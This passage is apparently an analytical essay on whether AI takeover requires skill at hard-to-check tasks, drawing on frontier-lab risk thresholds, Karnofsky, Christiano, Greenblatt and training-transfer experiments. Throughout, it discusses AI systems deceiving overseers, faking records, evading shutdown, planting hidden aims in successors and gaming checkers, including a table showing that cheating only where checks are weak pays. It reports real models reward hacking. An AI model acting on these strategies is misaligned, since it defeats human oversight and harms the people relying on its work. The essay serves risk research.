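A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in the real world. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches the level if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. OpenAI repeated this definition in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber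 capabilities* (2026), and put it more plainly in *Path to Astra*, the announcement that its model Astra had reached the level. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A model could reach the Critical level through skill at checkable tasks alone, because meeting either half of the definition is enough. Finding and exploiting a flaw is close to an ideal checkable task, because a developer can run the attack on a copy of the system and see whether it works. Devising a new strategy from a broad goal is harder to check because it takes more judgement, but a developer can still score whether the strategy worked in a test.

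Anthropic distinguishes known biological and chemical weapons from new ones. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, defines the CB-1 level as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic already treats some models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having reached this level.

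The CB-2 level concerns novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised it in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", and calls the change a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". In ConductAtlas' summary of the new version, a model reaches CB-2 if it could "functionally substitute for world-leading specialist expertise" in developing a novel biological or chemical weapon from start to finish.

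Making a biological weapon is a technical skill, but much of it is hard to check. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's assessment depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The most recent automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of asked a model to design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. A computer can score that kind of task, but nobody can safely release a new pathogen to find out whether the whole weapon works, so neither a developer nor a terrorist can practise the complete task.

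The argument from misuse fits hacking much better than biology. A developer can train a model on attacks at scale with automatic checks, and may have good reason to, since the same training helps the model find flaws that need fixing. A model would have to learn to design a new pathogen from a mixture of training on the parts of the task that can be scored, scientific reading, and transfer from other skills.

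It would be a mistake, though, to infer from these policies that only technical skills are dangerous. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the ability;
- the harm would be severe;
- people could not already cause the harm in the same way with older tools;
- the harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

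The second criterion favours checkable skills. OpenAI puts several other abilities in a separate group for further research, partly because some cannot yet be measured rigorously. These abilities include undermining safeguards over time and carrying out a long attack without human direction, successfully deceiving people where necessary. They are much closer to the skills that Barak and Edelman or Reed would consider essential for takeover.

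OpenAI's first framework set a Critical level for persuasion, reached when a model could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The company dropped the category in 2025, saying the risks did not fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument unconvincing. He accepted that society should deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

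OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes the company's further proposal for industry-wide thresholds on general capability, measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold would apply to a model's overall ability, so no one would have to decide in advance which skill was dangerous.

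OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement are relevant to Greenblatt's argument about technology. A model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's comparable threshold is two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. Both companies can measure such a change after it happens, but predicting it is harder. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that it had needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of its threshold.

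### Whether defenders keep up

Defenders can use AI too. A software company can use a model to look for flaws before it releases a program, and one fix can then protect every customer who installs it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it wants models with High cyber ability to help defenders while it limits misuse. If defenders use the same tools first, better hacking by AI need not lead to more successful attacks.

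Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate what an AI system can do from the power that people give it. In their view, organisations adopt new technology only as fast as people and institutions can change, and especially slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They expect this caution to continue, which would give laws, security practices and habits time to adapt. They also think the best defences against misuse often lie outside the model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.

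If they are right, the robot coup also becomes less likely, because armies would not hand their weapons to machines they had no good reason to trust.

The argument works well for the average organisation, but a catastrophe may depend on the least careful one. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X after an update. Its developer took it down but soon restored it, and people kept asking it questions. Because Grok is not a weapons system, the incident is weak evidence about armies, but it shows that a company can be reckless with a product used by millions of people and lose few of them.

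Attackers can also adopt a new tool much faster than the institutions they attack. A criminal group can start using a model on the day it comes out. A hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates the software, and must keep treating patients while the scanner is replaced. AI speeds up finding flaws more than any other part of defence. Installing the fixes everywhere requires budgets, contracts and staff, and happens at the slow pace Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Slow adoption is reassuring if the danger comes from organisations giving AI too much power, but much less so if it comes from outsiders using AI to attack them.

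The balance is different again in biology. Defenders start work only when people fall ill. A model might help them design a vaccine within days, but they would still have to test it on people, manufacture it and distribute it. An attacker has slow steps too, including growing the pathogen and learning to handle it, but can spend years on them in secret.

### Many copies of an ordinary worker

Holden Karnofsky makes a different argument, which doesn't assume that AI systems have exceptional skill. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, he asks what would happen if AI systems that were about as capable as people, but far more numerous, all tried to overthrow humanity.

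He imagines a single system that can do more or less any job a person could do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes vastly more computing power than running one copy. Once training is over, its owner can use the same machines to run copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed for advanced AI. He assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, or basic arithmetical operations, and that one copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> of them per second. The training budget would then pay for

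$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work by a single copy. That is 300 million copies working for a year, or 30 million working at ten times human speed for the same period. The larger number is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more machines, and do research on running more copies on each one.

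The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to train the first such system. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, and that Anthropic's Mythos probably took a little over a thousand times as much. Suppose a system trained with only as much computing power as Mythos were as capable as a person, and each copy needed as much to run as Karnofsky assumes. The computing power used for training could then run roughly 100,000 copies for a year, which is only about as many workers as a large technology company has. They would still be a formidable group if they were all skilled engineers who could work without sleep.

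The argument shows that AI systems might not need superhuman skill, but not that checkable skill is enough, because a system that can do any remote job can also negotiate, manage and judge character. Karnofsky relies on these abilities when he explains how the copies could avoid being switched off. They would look for an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could safely run servers and factories. To get it, they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. They might instead fake the records of the company that runs them, so that they seemed to be working hard for it.

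Copies that were good only at checkable work could do some of this. They could find security holes and perhaps make money from trading, where profits and losses give a score. Money would partly make up for being bad at persuasion, because a person can take a job in a warehouse without knowing or approving of what the warehouse is for. But money can't replace the judgement needed to tell a loyal employee from a police informer.

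Greenblatt described a violent variant to 80,000 Hours, in which AI systems secretly build enough industry to survive on their own and then kill most people with biological weapons. He thinks this would be possible in principle for systems that were only human-level, if they were fast and extremely well coordinated. He also thinks large conspiracies may be easier for AI systems than for people, who have to recruit others they can't fully trust. But he says the plan might fail because the AI systems' infrastructure could decay without human hands to build and repair things. They would need either robots or people who stayed loyal to them.

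Adding more copies also helps less than it seems to, because identical copies may make identical mistakes. Suppose that all the copies in a group share a blind spot covering 30% of the problems they face, and that each copy has a 10% chance of solving any other problem. One copy solves 7% of the problems. A hundred copies, each trying separately, solve about 70%, and a million copies still solve only about 70%.

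Even the rise to 70% requires some way of recognising the right answer when one copy finds it. A copy that breaks into a server has clearly succeeded, but if a hundred copies predict whether a general will change sides, there is no comparable way to tell which are right. A vote won't help if most of them share the same misconception about the general. Running many copies therefore improves performance on checkable tasks far more than on hard-to-check ones.

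Shared blind spots would also help defenders, since a trick that fools one copy may fool them all. The copies could reduce this problem by working from different information or by consulting models from other developers, but they would still lack the range of experience that a human organisation gets by hiring people with different careers. But similar copies might find it easier to predict and trust one another, which would help them conspire.

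### Which harms need which skills

How much skill at hard-to-check tasks an AI needs to cause a catastrophe depends on how much people help, knowingly or not. The table lists harms roughly from smallest to largest, and the amount of hard-to-check work mostly grows with scale, except for biological weapons. Even an attack with a known pathogen, which is far smaller than a takeover, involves work that nobody can score quickly or safely.

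| Harm | What people contribute | What the AI must do | How checkable the AI's work is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down one company's computers | The aim, the target and the timing | Find and exploit flaws in software | Very: the attack works on a copy or it doesn't |
| Cutting off a country's electricity for weeks | The aim and the timing | Break into many well-protected systems, stay hidden and hinder repairs | Breaking in is very checkable; staying hidden from real defenders is not |
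| Thousands of deaths from a known pathogen | The aim, the equipment and the laboratory work | Guide a novice and work out what has gone wrong | Partly: facts are quick to check, laboratory results are slow, and nobody can safely test a release |
| Millions of deaths from a new pathogen | The aim, the money and trained staff | Replace the world's leading specialists | Slightly: a computer can score some design work, but nobody can safely test the effect on people |
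| Takeover with robot armies that governments built | The money, the factories and the political will | Design and run the robots, defeat the off switch, hide its intentions and choose the moment | Engineering is checkable but often slow; hiding intentions and choosing the moment are hard to check |
| Takeover without willing help from governments | Labour and property, mostly without knowing the purpose | Raise money, hide a base, recruit allies, build an industry and win a conflict | Making money and hacking are fairly checkable; most of the rest is not |

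## The argument that the gap between the two kinds of skill is itself the danger

Poor skill at hard-to-check work may limit the harm an AI system can do, but it also limits how much AI can help people prevent harm. People have to judge whether a company's profits are honest, whether a policy is working, and whether an AI system that behaves well in tests will behave well outside them. If AI systems become far better at producing results than at helping people judge those results, people may lose track of what the systems are doing.

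### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Machine learning widens this gap by letting people search through vast numbers of strategies for reaching goals they can measure.

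People would direct these systems with proxies, measures that stand in for their goals. Christiano expects the proxies to diverge from those goals as the systems pursuing them grow stronger.

| What people want | What they can measure | How a system could eventually raise the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve consumers | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
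| Investments that change the world | Investors' belief that they have had an impact | Advisers who mislead the investors |
| Less crime | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Hiding police failures and suppressing complaints |
| Laws that solve problems | Voters' belief that the laws are working | Convincing stories that make the real problems harder to see |

For a while people would notice such failures and fix them by choosing better measures or banning particular tricks. Christiano thinks that as the world became more complicated, fixing the failures would also become too hard for people. They would hand that work to AI systems, again chosen for their measurable results. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a time, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

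Institutions already fail in this way without AI. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened around two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. But customers could check their statements and find accounts they had never asked for. A newspaper reported the pressure on staff in 2013, and regulators fined the bank in 2016.

Christiano's scenario requires people to lose the ability to make such discoveries. In the discussion *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. He also told the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes, because AI systems would be doing almost everything and would oppose reversing them.

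The second half of the 2019 essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack might set off so many failures among automated systems that people could not recover. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Replying to readers, however, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

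### Whether trial and error could produce this

In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody could train systems to do such things by trial and error. He asked how a developer would teach a system which kinds of extortion lead to an arrest several months later. To hide its failures, a police system would have to suppress surveys and studies while creative people tried to expose it. Doing this would require reasoning roughly as broadly as a person. Ngo argued that developers could probably teach such a system to pursue a vague goal such as "reduce crime", just as people follow vague instructions from an employer, so it would not be stuck with a crude measure.

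Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems. The systems in his scenario understand the world in detail, and it is their developers who proceed by trial and error. The developers cannot see what a system is aiming at, so they keep the systems whose results look good.

He also thought that skill learned on short tasks could generalize to longer ones. For example, a system that predicts the near future well might apply the same method repeatedly to predict further ahead. He pointed out that training that works on timescales from one second to one month already covers about six orders of magnitude, and that going from a month to two years adds only about one more.

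The disagreement then narrowed to what a system learns when people give it instructions and rate the results. It might learn to follow the instructions, or to do whatever those people would rate highly. The two goals lead to the same behaviour except where the raters can be fooled.

Ngo thought the first goal was more natural, because instructions are what the system receives, and for most of its training it would be too weak to fool anyone. He also expected society to check deployed systems much more thoroughly than developers check them in training, with thousands of experts studying their effects for years. Christiano answered that developers could not easily test which goal a system had learned, since its behavior would look good under either one, even over long periods. He put the chance of getting the good result, if people really tried, between 25% and 75%. Ngo later said he no longer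 fully endorsed his critique, because he had misunderstood what kind of system Christiano meant.

Christiano's clarification matters here because a system that could deceive a whole society for years would already have a great deal of hard-to-check skill. People would lack a way to make the system use that skill for them. Bowkis and colleagues describe a different gap in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, in which AI systems that are not trying to deceive anyone still produce badly mistaken research. Such mistakes can cause a catastrophe by accident, whereas misdirected skill could also lead to a takeover.

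Ngo raised a second doubt, which does not depend on the misunderstanding. He thinks most institutions are in little danger of pursuing any measure too hard. Politicians ignore much of what economists tell them about raising GDP, and the largest technology companies have enough money to survive without maximizing profit. Christiano answers that if AI makes measurable goals easier to reach, the people and firms that pursue them will succeed more often and gradually control more of the world's resources, even if competition does not become fiercer.

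### Losing influence without any deception

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a broader argument that does not depend on any AI system cheating or plotting. Economies and states have served people partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, a government would no longer need its citizens, and only laws and elections would keep it responsive to them. Losses in one area could also make the others worse, since people with no economic power find it harder to defend their political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, as they have often been less accountable than those that depend on taxes.

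If AI were weak at hard-to-check work, this process would probably be slower. People who still managed companies, taught children and decided court cases would be hard to replace, and could bargain for a share of what the machines produced. But a state that drew most of its revenue from automated factories and relied on robots for its defence might survive without them. It could also keep reporting excellent growth figures, because output is much easier to measure than how much say people have over their future.

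### Why safety research may fall behind

Christiano's scenario concerns a whole society, but a similar imbalance could arise inside a single AI company, between research that makes AI systems more capable and research that makes them safe.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin compares three ways of training an AI system to make money. A developer could score it on a virtual trading account, then on a real one, and finally on the value of a company it runs. Each test is more realistic and riskier than the one before, but the risk rises gradually, and even a reckless developer could learn from a few bankruptcies. Capabilities research has the same advantage. Experts may disagree about whether an idea is promising, but they eventually find out whether the model built with it does better on benchmarks.

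Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for alignment on a superhuman system. Developers could instead ask experts whether a piece of research looks right, but AI systems trained on those verdicts might learn to produce research that looks right whether or not it is.

A reader's reply to *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, illustrates how little judgement it might take to automate profitable work. An investor gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press a reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion. Before pressing the button, the investor withdraws the money and waits a year, so that lawyers, accountants and the police have time to find anything wrong. The reader thinks this approach could automate much of the economy, until the systems took control to get more reward. It would not work for alignment, because after a successful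 takeover nobody would be able to withhold the reward.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He points out that the difficulty of judging results will slow down capabilities research too, and that companies have a strong commercial reason to overcome that difficulty. He also thinks some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he proposes first automating the research that people can judge by experiment or mathematical proof, then using a huge amount of it to help automate the conceptual part safely. He calls this a "one-two punch" in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*.

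Carlsmith's category of conceptual research depends on whether the work can be checked, not on how deep the thinking is. He leaves out relativity, a giant conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Some important questions about alignment may also be testable. For instance, researchers can train a small model to hide a particular bad habit, then see whether a proposed inspection method finds it.

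The second step of the plan is less certain. An inspection method that finds habits researchers planted might miss habits that arise by accident, or fail on a system clever enough to recognise the inspection. Griffin thinks much depends on how far lessons from today's models apply to superhuman ones, and on whether models change gradually or in jumps. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, a method that worked on one has a fair chance of working on the next. But small steps would help less if they came too quickly for anyone to check the method between them.

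### How score-seeking systems could come to run the economy

Greenblatt's scenario, which he calls a "slopocalypse", begins with this kind of speed. He told Dwarkesh Patel that once AI systems match the top human experts at AI research, his median expectation is four or five years' worth of progress in one year. In the scenario, the systems excel at the research that developers can score most easily, such as making a small model learn faster. They do fairly well at work that is moderately easy to check, and these two abilities together are enough to keep progress going.

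Careful safety work lags behind because it requires somebody to think about what a new training method might do to models several generations later. Greenblatt says AI companies already find it much easier to hire people who can improve part of the training process than people who can think that far ahead. AI systems also begin to build their successors' practice environments, and people no longer fully understand what those environments reward.

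Developers currently correct bad behaviour by noticing that a model cheats, finding the training exercises that encouraged it, and changing them. In Greenblatt's scenario this works less well. The models grow harder to understand and more aware of their situation, so developers have trouble noticing the problem and tracing its cause. They keep rewarding whatever cheating they miss, and when they discover a trick only long after it happened, training against it favours tricks that stay hidden for longer.

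Companies then put the systems to work throughout the economy. To make this profitable, they only need to keep cheating rare enough that customers still benefit overall, so occasional, very severe incidents remain possible. Meanwhile, the systems come to pursue something like a high score in a wide range of situations, and some of their tricks involve gaining control of money or computers without anyone noticing.

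Greenblatt does not claim this is inevitable. AI systems might become careful and honest enough, early enough, that each generation makes the next more trustworthy. He thinks fairly ordinary measures might achieve this, such as fixing the faulty exercises, testing whether the fixes worked, and letting outsiders check. But these measures would take money and time, and he can easily imagine companies in a race neglecting them.

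### Whether punishment teaches honesty

Patel asked why punishing the cheating that developers find wouldn't teach models not to cheat, since most children grow up reasonably honest even though their parents catch only some of their lies. Greenblatt replied that children have social instincts from evolution that AI systems lack, and that AI systems go through far more trial and error, so they have many more chances to learn which kinds of cheating work. Patel answered that developers, unlike parents, can put millions of copies of a model in situations that appear unmonitored and adjust its parameters directly when it misbehaves.

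Invented numbers can help show when each of them would be right. Suppose checkers catch 95% of cheating on four-fifths of a model's tasks, but only 5% on the remaining fifth, which is hard to check. Compared with honest work, cheating earns one point more if it succeeds and one point less if checkers catch it.

| What the model learns to do | Average gain over honest work | Share of tasks on which it cheats | Share on which checkers catch it |
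|---|---|---|---|
| Never cheat | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Always cheat | −0.54 | 100% | 77% |
| Cheat only on the hard-to-check tasks | +0.18 | 20% | 1% |

Training would favour the third pattern. If a model moved to it from constant cheating, its developer would see the cheating fall from 77% of tasks to 1%, and might well conclude that the punishment had made the model honest. A harsher penalty would help, but it would have to exceed 19 points to remove the incentive to cheat on the hard-to-check tasks, and it would also apply to honest work that the checkers flagged by mistake.

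The third pattern is only possible if the model can tell which tasks are hard to check. If it can't, its best strategy is to be honest on every task, as Patel hopes. Better models are likely to be better at spotting hard-to-check tasks, so punishment may work best on weaker models, which need it least.

Patel also pointed out that models' behaviour in Anthropic's alignment audits has improved, though not steadily, even as companies have used much more reinforcement learning. Greenblatt suspects that the models recognise most of these situations as tests. Patel then asked how anyone could disprove a theory in which better results are compatible with growing danger. Greenblatt accepted that improving scores are some evidence of safety and said he would be more worried if they were getting worse.

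In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated blatantly and often. His more specific prediction, though, was that cheating would become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. By August 2026 he thought this had roughly happened, except that cheating had recently become more frequent, which he had not expected. The rise counts against his forecast, but it gives little reassurance that punishment works.

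The likelihood of takeover depends heavily on whether training teaches a model particular tricks or a general habit of pursuing a high score. Patel had assumed that it taught particular tricks, which would make takeover unlikely, because no training exercise rewards it. He became less sure after incidents in 2026 in which models appeared to invent new forms of deception.

### Whether many frauds add up to a takeover

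Patel also doubted that widespread fraud would amount to a takeover. An AI chief executive told to maximise quarterly profits might inflate them and bankrupt the company six months later, much as accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron in 2001. An economy full of such systems might suffer repeated sudden crashes, but nobody would end up in control of it.

Greenblatt answers that frauds would change as people discovered them. If auditors exposed the inflated profits after six months and the developer trained against that behaviour, the next successful fraud would have to last longer and survive closer inspection. Eventually the most reliable way to protect a score might be to gain control over the people who could revise it.

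But longer frauds would also take longer to learn, for the same reasons that business strategy is slow to learn. An AI could therefore learn to carry out frauds lasting weeks or months through direct practice, but the further skill needed for a lasting takeover would have to come mostly from transfer.

Greenblatt also describes a shorter route, in which the AI systems that build the next model secretly give it aims that suit them. This needs fewer conspirators and much less politics. It could be unusually easy to practise, because a system doing AI research could train small models with hidden aims and see whether the company's inspections found them.

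Patel's doubt that so many systems would join the same conspiracy applies less to this route. For the broader route, Greenblatt replies that models inherit traits from each other. He says Google DeepMind found that its models kept lamenting their own failures because of training data taken from earlier models, and that the trait survived even after researchers removed every example that looked like despair. If that habit can pass from model to model, a willingness to cheat might too. Companies could strengthen the connection between their systems by letting them share memories in a form that people cannot read. But systems could share a willingness to cheat without sharing a plan, and if each aimed for a high score for itself, it might do better by exposing the others.

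By the last step of Greenblatt's scenario, the AI systems are far more capable than people, so he does not show that a takeover could succeed without hard-to-check skill. But people have already handed over much of the power by then, as in the robot coup, so the systems would need less political skill to take the rest.

If AI systems stayed poor at judgement and people kept control of the most important institutions, the series of crashes that Patel describes would be more likely than a takeover. Those crashes could still kill a great many people if they hit power grids or food supplies. But the systems that caused them would probably be unable to keep power afterwards, so the view that takeover requires skill at hard-to-check tasks still holds on this point. That doesn't mean the period before AI systems gain this skill would be safe, because developers could already be training deception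 into the systems that more capable ones will be built from.

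## Training experiments: does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

The argument that AI systems cannot take over until they are skilled at hard-to-check tasks assumes that practice at checkable tasks gives them little of that skill. Reed expects such transfer to be weak, while Greenblatt expects it to be fairly good. Researchers can test this on a small scale by training a model only on checkable problems, then measuring how much it improves at other tasks.

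Toner gives a reason to expect some improvement. Models trained on mathematics and code seem to learn to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and split problems into parts. These tactics should help with many kinds of difficult task. But she also says researchers can't yet predict how much a gain on one task will carry over to another.

### From mathematics to other tests with answer keys

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. This open model had learned to predict text but had not yet learned to act as an assistant. One version was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The other was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to copy correct worked solutions written by a larger model. Both versions used the same problems, so the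 comparison isolates the training method fairly well.

| Average score (%) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Four other reasoning tests (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning average in the second row, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

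Training the model to copy solutions made it much worse at simple tasks such as following instructions. Reinforcement learning did not, probably because it strengthens answers the model already produces and so changes the model less. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning version's answer contained only 14 words or word pieces that the original model would have ranked differently. The answer from the version trained to copy solutions contained 158, many of them out of place in an email, such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

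Most of the average gain on the simple tasks comes from CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. The other three scores rose by 0.8 to 6.3 points. Huan and colleagues also compute a transferability index, which divides the average percentage improvement on other tests by the average percentage improvement on mathematics. They get about 29% for the simple tasks, but without CoQA the index would be about 5%.

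All twelve tests also have answer keys. The experiment is good evidence that skill at one checkable task can carry over to others, but it doesn't test whether that skill carries over to work that nobody can score automatically.

### From mathematics to open-ended requests

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to testing this. They trained several small models with the same method and number of prompts, and varied only the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. They trained some models on competition mathematics and checked the answers automatically. They trained others on ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on human preferences.

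The researchers then gave every model seven checkable tests in mathematics, science and code, along with two tests of open-ended requests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In the open-ended tests, a judge model compares each answer with one written by an older version of GPT-4.

A simple way to summarise the results is a transfer ratio:

$$T = \frac{\text{average gain on hard-to-check tasks}}{\text{average gain on checkable tasks}}$$

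*T* is 0 if training on checkable tasks left scores on the other tasks unchanged, and 1 if both kinds of score rose by the same number of points. The table gives *T* for the models that practised only mathematics. The last column gives the open-ended gain of models that practised chat requests directly.

| Starting model | Gain on checkable tests (points) | Gain on open-ended tests (points) | Transfer ratio | Open-ended gain from direct practice (points) |
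|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.1 | 31.7 | 3.1 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.1 | 22.4 | 1.3 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 17.1 |

Much of the 3.1 ratio probably reflects a very low starting point, so it supports Greenblatt's view less strongly than it seems to. Qwen3-4B-Base had never learned to hold a conversation. About a quarter of its answers on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with about 3% after mathematics training. A model that learns to answer the question and stop will do better at almost everything, so the improvement is weak evidence of better judgement.

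The Llama model's open-ended scores rose by 2.5 and 1.2 points, about a ninth of the gain from direct practice. For the two Qwen models, the share was between a half and three-fifths. I would put more weight on the Llama result because that model, like the models companies sell, had already learned to act as an assistant before the experiment began. However, it also gained little on the checkable tests, so its ratio is one small number divided by another.

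More training on checkable tasks did not close the gap. Between a third of the way through training and the end, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics rose from 27.2% to 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while the one trained on chat requests rose from 42.4% to 61.2%. General-Reasoner-4B, a released model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored 30.3%. Variety helped a little. The same starting model scored 35.1% after training on 5,000 checkable questions from science, business, economics and history.

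Toner guesses that training on checkable tasks will generalise well enough that developers will need only small, hand-made sets of training tasks in other areas. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, a small set was effective. Training on 1,000 chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 34.8%, which was higher than the score after training on 5,000 mathematics problems. But training on mathematics first did not make the chat training more effective. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored about the same on Arena-Hard as one trained only on chat, and 12 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

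Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. The chat-trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.2% on a standard mathematics test, even though only 4.4% of its prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The model trained on mathematics scored 79.8%. *MARO* (2026) reports a similar effect from training on social games, with gains of roughly 2.5 to 3.3 points in mathematics and instruction-following. Hard-to-check practice may teach general reasoning. Alternatively, the models may already have been able to do the mathematics, and almost any sensible practice would have brought out that ability.

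The open-ended scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9% to 8.9%. The order stayed the same, but a transfer ratio based on the second judge's scores would be quite different. The chat-trained model may also have an unfair advantage, because it was trained to produce answers that one model rates highly and was then graded by another model.

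Reasoning at length before answering can help models with open-ended requests if developers train them to reason on such requests. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained pairs of models on real user requests with a reward model, and let only one of each pair reason first. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 45.6 to 58.7 but the creative writing score only from 83.6 to 84.3. In another of the four main pairs, the model that reasoned scored slightly lower on creative writing. *R2-Write* (2026) found a similar gap in released models, which reasoning helped much less with writing than with mathematics.

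### Turning judgement into a score

If transfer is weak, developers can try to train hard-to-check skills directly, but they need a way to score them. A common method is to break a judgement into a list of smaller ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads a question and a good reference answer, then writes a rubric. The model labels each item in the rubric as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. A judge model then decides whether an answer meets each item, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

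Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. An answer might earn 5 points for an essential item, listing the danger signs and saying when to go to hospital; 3 points for an important item, giving a safe dose of medicine; and 1 point for an optional item, being reassuring. An answer that does everything except give a safe dose scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67. The training program can use that number just as it would use the result of a coding test.

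Rubrics seem to work better than asking a judge for one overall mark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports consistent gains from using rubrics instead of overall marks in medical reasoning and science questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes work in which combining automatic checks with rubrics did better than using either alone.

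Some methods need no rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to learn a reward that recognises expert writing, because models trained without a reliable check tend to write fluently but badly. *SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of a model's reasoning, regardless of its answer. After practice on open-ended questions, its model made relative gains of 26.6% on planning, 11.8% on creative writing and 9.8% on information and advice in WildBench, a test built from real user requests. This is evidence that developers can train such skills directly without an answer key, but it doesn't show that skill at checkable tasks carries over.

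Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language fall between tasks that can be checked and tasks that cannot. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model wrote proofs good enough for a gold medal on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, called such proofs hard to verify because they run to several pages and take experts hours to mark. A judge model can still score them by looking for gaps in the argument, much as a human examiner would.

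Success with proofs gives some hope of training other hard-to-check skills, but proofs are an unusually favourable case. Mathematicians nearly always end up agreeing on whether a proof is correct, and they can in principle translate it into a formal language for a computer to check. Nobody can translate a plan for winning over a general into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI also did not publish its training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's success came from direct practice on proofs.

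### How models learn to please the judge

A judge's score partly reflects things other than quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

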